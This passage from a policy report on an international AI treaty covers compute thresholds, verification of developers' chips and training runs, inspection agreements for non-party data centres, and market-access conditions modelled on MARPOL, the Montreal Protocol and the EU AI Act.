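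Drafters could remove that incentive by making the cap fall automatically unless the parties voted to stop it. If the cap fell to a third of its level each year, it would be 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. A government that blocked every vote would then face a stricter cap. The weakness is that g is uncertain. If g were close to 1.09, the schedule would soon ban a lot of harmless work.

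The technical body could correct the schedule by repeating an experiment each year. It would train a model with a fixed amount of computation, using the best methods it knew of worldwide, and measure how much the results had improved. If they had barely changed, the parties could pause the reductions. If they had improved sharply, the body could use its emergency power. The experiment would underestimate progress if a laboratory kept its best method secret, so the parties should set the limit somewhat lower than the result implies.

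A revised threshold should take effect on the same day for developers inside and outside the treaty. If the market-access and supply conditions refer to "the threshold in force" rather than a number, parties whose constitutions allow this will not have to amend their laws after every vote. The annex also needs a rule for training already under way, because a slow run on a few chips could last for years. Every developer should have the same short, fixed period to finish or stop, so that no one can keep the old limit by starting a long run just before a vote.

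## Verifying developers inside and outside the treaty

A compute threshold restrains developers only if someone can check that they stay below it. Verification has five steps: developers declare their chips and large training runs, a verification agency locates the chips, inspectors check how developers use them, testers examine the finished models, and investigators follow up on doubts. A party to the treaty can order its own companies to cooperate with every step. For a developer outside the treaty, the coalition must either work without the developer's help or get the developer's agreement, and often that of the developer's government too.

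Verification technology is only partly ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), methods that depend on people are closer to use, because a whistleblower programme needs no new technology.

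| Step | Main methods | Readiness | What it can expose | Host state's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | Chip registers, notice of large runs | Reporting is ready | Cluster sizes and the timing of new models | Needed to compel a developer, but not to use a foreign supplier's records |
| Locate | Satellites, power records, location checks on chips | Ready for large sites only | The position and size of a site | Not needed for satellites, but needed for local power records |
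| Check use | Inspectors, power and network sensors, re-running, secure hardware | Inspectors are ready, but much of the equipment needs years of work | Code, data and parameters | Needed |
| Test models | Tests that keep both sides' data private | Pilots work, but a great power might defeat the protection | Parameters and the testers' own secrets | Not needed for models on sale in party states |
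| Investigate doubts | Short-notice visits, interviews, whistleblowers | Ready, but of unknown reliability | Whatever the staff know | Needed for visits, but not to hear a witness abroad |

### Declaring chips and training runs

A declaration lists a developer's chips and their locations, and describes each training run above the reporting threshold. It isn't proof by itself, but it gives inspectors specific claims to check, and a false entry counts as a breach. Governments have little experience checking such claims. Ansari points out that American, European and British arrangements have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

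Manufacturers' records can provide a check on what developers declare. Ansari thinks a register that tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction is feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023. If suppliers' records showed 50,000 chips going to a company that declared 42,000, the agency would ask about the other 8,000. The comparison would not reveal how the company trains its models, but rivals could use the declarations to work out when a large new model was coming. The agency should therefore publish totals and keep individual entries confidential.

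### Finding the chips

A developer's declarations will omit whatever it wants to hide. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how small a computing site the main detection methods can find. They put the limit for satellites at about 10 megawatts of power, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site that size needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. Smaller sites use the same cooling units as ordinary shops and offices.

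The table combines those findings with the computing rate from the previous section, 4.95 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each H100.

| H100-equivalents | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Computation in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | 234 days | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those at hotels and supermarkets | 23 days | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
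| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building | 2.3 days | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult to hide | 6 hours | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

A developer could therefore break a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP within weeks, using a site too small for satellites to pick out. The 10,000-chip figure is uncertain because it rests on one open-source study, in which the software missed four sites, all below 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

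Power companies' records are of limited help in identifying AI data centers, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and hospitals also draw large, steady loads. The agency would also need the host state's cooperation to see the records.

The research group Epoch AI has located only about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but it has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. Tracking new chips from the factory would stop that number from growing, so the search for hidden chips would be hardest when the treaty began.

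A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The method could show that a chip had left the country where its owner declared it, but it could not identify the building the chip was in.

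### Checking what the chips do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first. Inspectors could count machines, check seals and switch equipment off, but could not tell by looking at a chip what it was calculating.

Inspectors could look for banned training runs by accounting for the chips' time. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a 10²⁴ FLOP run takes about 560,000. If inspectors can explain more than 92 percent of the month's hours, the remainder is too small for a banned run. But a developer could spread the run over a year, and inspectors would then have to explain more than 99.4 percent of the year's hours. This accounting would probably be difficult against a determined cheat, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International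 Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

Power meters and other sensors give a rough check. According to Ansari, software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, but the customers in that test weren't trying to disguise their work. Errors near 5 percent would also be far too large for a yearly account that has to be accurate to within 0.6 percent.

Network taps record the data that passes between chips, so inspectors can compare it with the work a developer has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a related method that fingerprints all data entering and leaving a cluster. The fingerprints provide raw evidence for later checks, but only for clusters that inspectors know about.

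Re-running parts of the training is more exact. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters and gives the agency a hash of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. Inspectors later choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training for those intervals and check whether they get the same result. Repeating the training exposes the code, the data and the parameters, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. It therefore has to be done on machines that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

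Hardware-enabled mechanisms would build the checks into the equipment. In one design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. It counts the chip's operations, keeps a signed record and can stop unlicensed work. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. If manufacturers started now, the devices would be in general use between 2032 and 2034.

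Governments would also have to trust whoever made the devices. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock if its processors disagreed. They also suggest that inspectors take apart about one in 1,000 finished devices. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If it had tampered with only one, the chance would be 0.1 percent, and Aarne and Petrie warn that a single device may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

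### Testing a model without taking it

Developers are reluctant to give their best models to foreign testers. Testers also need to keep their tests secret, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model to pass. Confidential computing addresses both problems by running the test in a protected part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read.

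*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected the test code together and then ran it on data that each kept private. Harack thinks existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it if China or the United States were determined to break in. For state secrets, he proposes a neutral data centre that both sides guard. The developer would bring its data there, and hashes from the original training would prove that it was the right data.

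Ansari notes that the confidential mode on current AI chips cannot yet cover work spread over many chips. Frontier training uses thousands, so for now the mode is better suited to a bounded test of a finished model than to recording its training.

### Following up doubts

Inspectors need the right to visit undeclared buildings at short notice, because scheduled visits to declared sites will not resolve suspicions about other sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has let its parties request such visits since 1997, but none has ever done so. A government that demands a visit is embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. An AI agency should therefore carry out some short-notice visits at random, so that a visit does not imply an accusation.

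Interviews and whistleblower programmes can reveal violations that no sensor records, such as forbidden research on a small number of machines. Baker and colleagues consider both methods fairly simple to set up, but the methods' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The treaty can require parties to protect whistleblowers from dismissal and prosecution. A non-party may treat whistleblowers as spies, so the coalition would have to offer them a safe way to report and, in serious cases, asylum.

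A developer's refusal to be inspected can itself count as evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state won't cooperate. This presumption is fair when the state has promised to cooperate. An outside developer has made no such promise, so its refusal leaves its conduct unverified but does not show a breach.

### What the coalition can check without the developer's help

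Much of what the coalition can learn about an outside developer comes from records in the coalition's own territory. Chip makers know whom they supplied, and customs data can show unusual chip shipments through third countries. These records identify buyers, but a two-year-old sales record does not show where a chip is today or how it is being used.

Cloud companies in party states already record which chips each customer uses, and for how long, so that they can bill for them. Ansari describes a proposal in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at a set fraction of the threshold, without reading the customer's code. If the ban applied at 10²⁴ FLOP, the warning could come at 280,000 chip-hours, halfway to the threshold. Because a customer can divide its work between providers, the providers would have to send their totals to the agency. They still couldn't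 see machines that the developer owns in its home country.

States can also observe developers from outside through their own national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence. These need no consent and are the main source of information about a closed laboratory. However, a government may refuse to reveal how it learned something, leaving other governments unable to judge the claim. To keep the standard of proof equal, the treaty could let secret intelligence start an inquiry but require evidence that the developer can see and answer before any finding against it.

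The remaining option is voluntary inspection. An outside developer that wants customers or chips in party states may well offer it, but its government can object. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A reliable arrangement therefore needs both the developer and its host state to sign.

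### Nuclear inspection without treaty membership

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects facilities in countries that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel have item-specific safeguards agreements, which cover named facilities and materials rather than a whole country. India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection by 2014 and kept its military sites out. Israel's agreement covers a small American-supplied reactor at Soreq but not the Dimona complex, where Israel is widely believed to have made plutonium for weapons. Foreign suppliers often insisted on such agreements before selling.

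For 2024, the IAEA found that the items under safeguards in these three states had remained in peaceful activities, but this finding did not cover their other facilities. According to a UN background paper (2025), the IAEA's General Conference ordered a study of safeguards in the Middle East in 1988, pending Israel's acceptance of inspections at all its nuclear facilities. Israel has still not accepted such inspections.

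Conclusions also vary among states with full safeguards agreements. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that for 92 states the agency could vouch for the material they had declared but not for the absence of secret activities. An AI agency could grade its conclusions in the same way, certifying that one site complied, that all of a developer's declared computing complied, or that all of it complied and the agency had found no sign of undeclared work.

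In 1971 Taiwan signed a three-way safeguards agreement with the IAEA and the United States, and inspections continued after Taiwan lost its place in the agency. American involvement gave Taiwan a strong reason to keep admitting inspectors, because its nuclear programme depended on American supplies.

Inspectors had been visiting Taiwan for years when Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist, defected to the United States in 1988 with information about secret weapons work. The United States then pressed Taiwan to end the work and shut down a research reactor. An AI treaty would likewise need sources inside developers, however good its monitoring instruments were.

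### A draft agreement for one data centre

The equivalent for a data centre in a non-party could have four signatories: the verification agency, the host state, the operator, and the party state that supplied the chips. Its main terms might read:

An inspection agreement for a site in a non-party state covers every AI chip there, whoever owns or rents it, and the operator must also declare all computing that it controls or rents elsewhere. The host state must admit the Agency's inspectors and let them install sealed instruments, but this does not make it a Party to the treaty. The operator must provide the same notices, records and access as a developer in a Party, and the Agency must apply the same standard of proof. The Agency may examine code, data and model parameters only on equipment that both it and the operator have inspected, and may take away only the agreed results. The operator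 must give 30 days' notice before moving a chip, and the agreement continues to apply to the chip wherever it goes. If the Agency cannot account for 50,000 chip-hours in any month, the operator must switch off the affected chips until the Agency restores its checks. The Agency must publish its conclusion about the site and draw none about other sites. If the agreement ends, all of these terms except those on the Agency's conclusions continue to apply to all chips supplied under it.

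The second sentence of paragraph 1 corrects a weakness in the nuclear model. Item-specific safeguards let India keep a military programme alongside an inspected civilian one. In the same way, a developer could show inspectors one lawful data centre while training a banned model in another. The agency cannot confirm the list of other sites by itself, but it can compare the list with records from suppliers and cloud companies.

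Paragraph 6 sets its limit in chip-hours because large clusters work quickly. Fifty thousand chip-hours is less than a tenth of the computing needed for a 10²⁴ FLOP run. A cluster of 10,000 chips uses that much in five hours, and one of 1,000 chips takes about two days. Nuclear inspectors who lose sight of a uranium store can often weigh and sample the material when they return. But a chip looks the same whatever it has calculated, so inspectors may never be able to reconstruct what it did during a gap in the record.

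Inspections can stop even while the legal duty to allow them remains, as happened in Iran. The IAEA stopped its inspections there when Israel began attacking nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). Twelve days later, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation. In response, the agency's Director General told the IAEA board that the safeguards agreement was still in force and that a national law could not change the agency's obligations (IAEA, 2025). He was right about the law, but that did not get his inspectors back into the facilities. Paragraph 6 is meant to prevent this situation by requiring the operator to stop work when inspectors can no longer monitor it, although a host state that had expelled the inspectors could ignore that duty too.

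### What several imperfect checks add up to

No single method is reliable, so most proposals combine several. In an example with invented figures, a developer carries out one hidden training run. Supply-chain records have a 45 percent chance of revealing it within a year, satellites and power data 30 percent, whistleblowers and interviews 30 percent, and inspectors' accounting of chip-hours 60 percent.

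If the checks are independent, the chance that all four fail is

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.108,

so the chance of detection is about 89 percent. If an outside developer refuses to admit inspectors, the last check disappears and the chance falls to 73 percent.

Treating the checks as independent is optimistic, because a government that helps a developer hide a project can defeat several checks at once. Suppose this happens in one case out of four and every check then fails. To keep the same average success rates as before, the checks must succeed a third more often in the remaining cases, at rates of 60, 40, 40 and 80 percent. All four then fail together in only 2.9 percent of those remaining cases, but the overall chance of detection is 0.75 × 0.971, or 73 percent.

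| Checks in use | Independent | One case in four defeats them all |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 89% | 73% |
| Without the inspectors' accounting | 73% | 64% |
| All four and a fifth that works half the time | 95% | 74% |

In the correlated case, adding more checks cannot raise the total chance of detection above 75 percent. The coalition would gain more by protecting one check from the government's influence. If foreign suppliers' records kept their 45 percent chance of detection even when the government was helping the developer, the total for the four checks would rise from 73 to 83 percent. Records held abroad are therefore more valuable than they would seem from their detection rate alone.

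More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of four independent checks wrongly flagged 5 percent of lawful sites a year, about 19 percent of lawful sites, or 37 out of 200, would receive at least one flag. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training, so the real rate is unknown. One flag should lead to questions, not a finding of breach. Developers outside the treaty would find it harder to show that a flag was wrong, which is another reason to offer them inspection on the same terms as those inside it.

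### Fitting the duties and limits to the evidence

Some duties can be equal in practice from the start. Every developer can register chips bought from party states and submit a model for testing before selling it there, and the coalition can check both on its own territory. It can check a cap on total training only if the developer opens all its data centres. The coalition could word a research ban identically for everyone, but it should not claim to have verified compliance in a country where it cannot interview anyone.

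When evidence about outsiders is limited, the coalition can keep the standard of proof equal in two ways. It could accept equally limited evidence from its own developers, which would weaken the treaty for everyone, or it could require full evidence from anyone who wants the benefits of access. The second approach is stricter on outsiders, but the draft agreement above gives them a way to meet that requirement.

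Because inspectors can mismeasure a run, the cap should be set below the level the parties consider dangerous. If they thought danger began at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors might underestimate a run by a factor of three, the cap should be no higher than 10²⁴. Lowering the cap does much less about hidden clusters, whose owners are already ignoring it. For those, the margin has to be time to respond before a run finishes. Sixty-four H100s can complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a year, so a coalition that wants a year's warning has to find clusters of 64 chips. Satellites cannot find clusters that small, so the coalition would have to depend on chip records and human sources. If it relied on satellites alone, it could claim to prevent only hidden runs of well over 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever the treaty's cap.

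The parties should also agree in advance when the agency will withdraw its assurance. A natural trigger would be losing track of so many of a developer's chip-hours that the agency can no longer rule out a single banned run. The rule should apply to developers in both party and non-party states, whether the cause was a broken sensor or an expelled inspector. Otherwise every lapse would lead to a political argument about whether to trust a particular government.

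### Whether better technology can solve the problem

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, doubt that technology can remove all these obstacles. A government will trust a monitoring device only if it can examine how the device works, but that knowledge also helps anyone trying to tamper with the device. Inspection can also destroy the value of what is inspected. A cyber weapon is much less useful once an opponent knows what it is, whereas a state can still fire shells that foreigners have counted.

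Another objection is that detection must come early enough for other states to stop a violation before it changes the balance of power. A negotiator would need to know how long it takes to discover a violation, how quickly the violator could finish, and whether anyone could intervene before then. Each government would also ask how exposed it would be if the arrangement collapsed, and how to move from present conditions to the proposed system.

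Third, they find no clear historical case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and its leading members had nuclear weapons as a substitute. They consider the IAEA a poor precedent because its intrusive inspections apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons.

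The later technical work answers the first objection best. In a 2025 report, Trager himself and his co-authors expect data-centre rules to become verifiable, even on pessimistic assumptions about secrecy and technical progress. Their approach combines simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have checked. Aarne and Petrie's paired processors address the same dilemma, because neither bloc has to trust a device built only by the other. Engineers have not yet shown that such systems can withstand a great power, so this answer is still only a plausible research programme.

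The objection about timely detection largely stands. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous systems come to need less computing power. Secure chips and neutral data centres do not help find undeclared clusters.

Better verification can make new agreements possible. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. But both countries kept missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft, which could substitute for the ones they gave up. Countries would give up more under an AI treaty if no other technology offered the same advantage as the AI they restricted.

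Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest considering an international monopoly, in which one shared body would develop the most advanced AI. Inspectors could then look for any large project outside it, without deciding which training runs were permitted. States would still have to track chips and trust the shared body with enormous power. They conclude that it is too early to choose between a monopoly, verified limits and a non-proliferation system.

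The paper does identify one favourable condition, which is that companies still lead AI development. Governments can let outsiders inspect a company more easily than a military programme, but the paper predicts that states will take a larger role as AI becomes more powerful. A coalition that wants inspectors in a foreign commercial data centre would therefore do well to negotiate access before the operator takes on military work.

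## Making market access depend on meeting the same rules

An outside developer is unlikely to open its data centre to inspectors unless it gets something in return. If it has paying customers in party states, the coalition can offer to let it keep them. A party can decide what anyone may sell on its own territory, even though it cannot order a foreign company to train its models in a particular way. Paragraph 3 of the model clause therefore allows a developer from a non-party to sell in a party's territory only if the developer shows that it meets that party's own standards.

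The developer can still refuse to comply and sell elsewhere. Its incentive to comply depends on how much it earns in the coalition's markets, how much compliance would cost, and whether the coalition can keep out products that don't meet the rules.

### Ships of non-parties in port

The best-established model is MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, from 1973. Article 5(4) requires parties to apply its rules to the ships of non-parties as far as necessary to ensure that these ships receive "no more favourable treatment". MARPOL does not bind the country where such a ship is registered, but the ship enters a party's territory when it docks, and inspectors there can hold it to the same rules as any other ship.

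Lo Piccolo explains in *What is the “no more favourable treatment” clause* that the clause exists so that shipowners in countries that ratify a treaty do not lose business to owners in countries that do not. In Britain, *The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 1995* applied the principle to the crew as well as the ship.

A ship from a party state carries certificates from its home authorities, and inspectors normally accept them unless they see clear grounds for doubt. A ship from a non-party usually has no equivalent certificate, so inspectors have to examine the ship itself. Under guidance on MARPOL's air-pollution rules from the Paris MoU, an arrangement among port authorities in Europe and Canada, inspectors should apply Article 5(4) in such cases. For ships too small to need a certificate, they should judge whether the ship's condition and equipment meet the requirements.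 If a ship fails, the port can detain it until the owner repairs it.

The non-party's ship must therefore meet the same standard but often undergoes a longer inspection. An AI treaty would probably work similarly. A developer from a party state could show a licence from a regulator whose work the coalition already checks, while an outside developer would have to open its own records.

Port inspection works because a cargo ship cannot earn money without entering ports, and most of the evidence is on board, in its engines, tanks and logbooks. Detention is expensive for the owner. Ports in the same region also share their results, so a ship cannot easily escape by sailing to the next country.

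An AI model can be sold over the internet without ever passing an inspection. The customer may be in Paris, while the server and the training records are in a country outside the treaty. A coalition would have to control access itself by forbidding app stores, cloud platforms, payment companies and business customers from dealing with unapproved developers. Individuals could still get around the ban by disguising their location. Large companies would be much less likely to try, so the rule would most hurt developers that sell mainly to businesses.

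### The ozone treaty's trade bans

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with states that have not joined. *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, required parties to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Parties also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing them from non-parties. They had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, except for equipment that reduces emissions.

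Paragraph 8 lifts the trade bans for a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the Protocol's limits and has submitted data to show it. The non-party must also comply with Article 4 itself, which means applying the trade bans to other non-parties. Otherwise it could buy banned chemicals from a state outside the treaty and pass them on to the parties.

The exemption has been useful in practice. UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* applied it to Colombia from January 1993 until the Protocol entered into force for that country. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*, other states that notified the secretariat and sent supporting data by 31 March 1993 could receive a provisional exemption from the export bans while a committee reviewed the data. The next meeting of the parties then took the final decision. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists later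 cases, including Tajikistan, Poland and Kenya, which had not accepted a particular amendment.

Those later cases arose because the Protocol treats a state as a non-party for any substance whose controls it has not accepted. An AI treaty needs the same rule. Otherwise a state could ratify a framework convention, stay out of the protocol on training, and still claim a party's trading rights for its developers.

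Paragraph 8 also makes the ozone bans a good model for equal obligations. A state can regain access by doing what the parties do, even if it never joins. MIRI proposes import bans on AI services developed in non-party countries. Without an exemption for compliant developers, such a ban would punish careful and reckless companies equally. Paragraph 8 puts the burden of proof on whoever wants access. This fits an argument by Miotti and Wasil, reported in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, that developers should supply affirmative evidence of safety.

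Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol asked the parties to consider banning products made with ozone-depleting chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that such a ban was not feasible at that stage. A coalition would face the same difficulty if it tried to exclude every car, drug or computer program designed with an unapproved AI system. It would do better to start with AI models and the services that run on them.

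### Certifying states instead of developers

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for applying these ideas to AI. Under its five-step system, an international body would certify states, which would then regulate the companies on their territory.

1. A group of states creates an International AI Organization (IAIO), which writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
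2. Each state that wants certification puts the standards into its own law and sets up a regulator. The proposal suggests three licences: one for developing and deploying each model above a compute threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, one for companies that use large amounts of computation for training, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The IAIO audits the state. It checks the law and whether the regulator can reliably enforce it.
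4. Certified states allow imports of AI products only if every jurisdiction in the supply chain has a certificate. They can also restrict exports of chips and other inputs to uncertified states.
5. A state that stops enforcing the standards loses its certificate, and its developers lose access to those markets.

The IAIO could also require each certified state to write the trade restrictions into its law. Enforcement would then happen by default, whereas most treaties depend on governments having the political will to punish a violation. Trager and colleagues concede that a core group would find it harder to agree on this stronger version, and that it might collapse if one or two large markets left.

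Aviation has a similar arrangement. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses foreign regulators, rather than individual airlines, against international safety standards, and it can bar a country's airlines from flying to the United States if its regulator falls short. China likewise accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet the international minimum.

Certifying states has two practical advantages for AI. National regulators would inspect the companies, so fewer foreigners would see a developer's code and training methods. A small country without enough specialists could ask the IAIO to monitor its developers, which would make certification much cheaper.

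But certification does not guarantee an equal standard of proof. American inspectors would examine American companies, and the IAIO would examine only the American inspection system, while a developer in a smaller country might have IAIO staff in its offices. The IAIO's audits of the American system would have to be strict enough to show that American companies had faced checks as demanding as that developer's.

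A careful developer in an uncertified state has a more serious complaint. It could meet every technical standard and still lose its customers because its government had refused to regulate its competitors. Trager and colleagues mention inspecting individual firms as an option, but warn that this could be controversial and make state certification less attractive. A treaty that promises equal obligations should accept those risks and let individual developers qualify, perhaps through the data-centre inspection agreement described in the previous section, if the host state permits it.

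The proposal covers only civilian AI and excludes systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. A government could therefore try to evade the rules by placing a forbidden project under its defence ministry. Trager and colleagues expect the most serious risks to appear first in the private sector and think military limits would take longer to negotiate. That was a reasonable judgement in 2023, but a treaty with this exclusion would need separate rules for state laboratories.

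### The EU AI Act as a working case

The European Union already applies a market-access condition to AI. Its AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there before entering the market, which gives regulators someone to contact and hold responsible.

All providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, although the Act relaxes some documentation duties for open models. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

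A voluntary code of practice gives providers one way to show that they comply. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused the whole code in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

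A company that has not signed the code must show the European Commission, the EU's executive, by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with the code's and explain the differences. The Commission also warns that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information. Signing therefore makes compliance easier to demonstrate. An AI treaty could similarly offer outside developers a standard way to prove compliance and accept another if it is equally strong.

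The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gives models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

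The office used its powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security and independent testing, and its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training-data summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the office. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

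Requests and questions are early steps that fall short of a fine or a ban. If a company's answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate its model directly. These evaluations will require specialists, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only 36 staff in the evaluation unit. A coalition that also had to inspect training records would need many more.

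The EU also faces pressure from the developers' home government. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Foreign developers have accepted duties under the AI Act in order to sell in a large market, but the EU has not yet shown that it would exclude a leading American model whose developer refused to comply. European businesses that depended on the model would also object to its exclusion, which is a good reason to require approval before they come to rely on it.

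### When an outside developer would comply

A simple calculation shows how the coalition's share of a developer's sales affects its choice. All the figures are illustrative. Suppose an outside developer would sell $1 billion of AI services a year if nobody restricted it, and its profit falls by 40 cents for every dollar of sales it loses. If a fraction s of its sales is in the coalition, refusing to comply costs it

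$400 million × s

in profit each year.

Under a light version of the treaty, the developer has to register, report incidents and admit inspectors, which costs $30 million a year. It gains by complying if s is above 30/400, or 7.5 percent.

A stricter version adds a cap on training. Suppose that working within the cap costs the developer a fifth of its sales outside the coalition, because some rivals there can offer more powerful models. It loses nothing extra inside the coalition, where every seller has the same cap. Full compliance then costs

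$30 million + $80 million × (1 − s),

and the developer gains by complying if s is above about 23 percent.

| Coalition's share of the developer's sales | Revenue lost by refusing | Profit lost by refusing | Cost of light duties | Cost with the cap | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million | $106 million | Refuse both |
| 10% | $100 million | $40 million | $30 million | $102 million | Accept light duties, refuse the cap |
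| 25% | $250 million | $100 million | $30 million | $90 million | Accept either |
| 50% | $500 million | $200 million | $30 million | $70 million | Accept either |
| 75% | $750 million | $300 million | $30 million | $50 million | Accept either |

As the coalition grows, the developer has more sales to lose, and fewer of its remaining customers can buy from uncapped rivals. A coalition that accounts for a tenth of the developer's sales might get it to report incidents but could not get it to accept the cap.

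The result changes if the condition applies only to the model on sale, because the developer could train a weaker model for the coalition's customers and keep a more powerful one for everyone else. If running two models costs an extra $40 million a year, this option costs $70 million in total, which is cheaper than full compliance whenever the coalition accounts for less than half of the developer's sales. The coalition's customers would get a compliant model, but the training the coalition wanted to stop would continue abroad. The condition should therefore cover every model that the developer and its affiliates train, wherever they intend to sell it.

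The incentive to comply also depends on a developer's size. A developer with sales of $50 million would lose at most $20 million in profit by refusing, so it could not justify spending $30 million to comply even if all its customers were in party states. The coalition's own small companies would have the same problem.

The calculation also assumes that the developer cares mainly about ordinary sales. If its owners believe that a banned training run has a 10 percent chance of earning $10 billion, the run is worth $1 billion to them on average, well above the $400 million a year they could lose by refusing, so market access gives the coalition little influence over them. MIRI argues that such companies have strong incentives to go further, because they would keep the profits if they succeeded but would not pay for the damage if they caused a catastrophe.

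Even if an outside developer refuses to follow the rules, the ban protects companies in party states from losing customers at home to a rival that avoided the costs of compliance. It does not protect their sales in countries outside the treaty.

### What trade law allows

Most large economies belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules limit discrimination between trading partners. Access to a model over the internet probably counts as a service, in which case each member's duties depend partly on the sectors it has agreed to open. Trager and colleagues note that it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI at all. Assuming it does, they conclude that the import restrictions they propose would probably be lawful.

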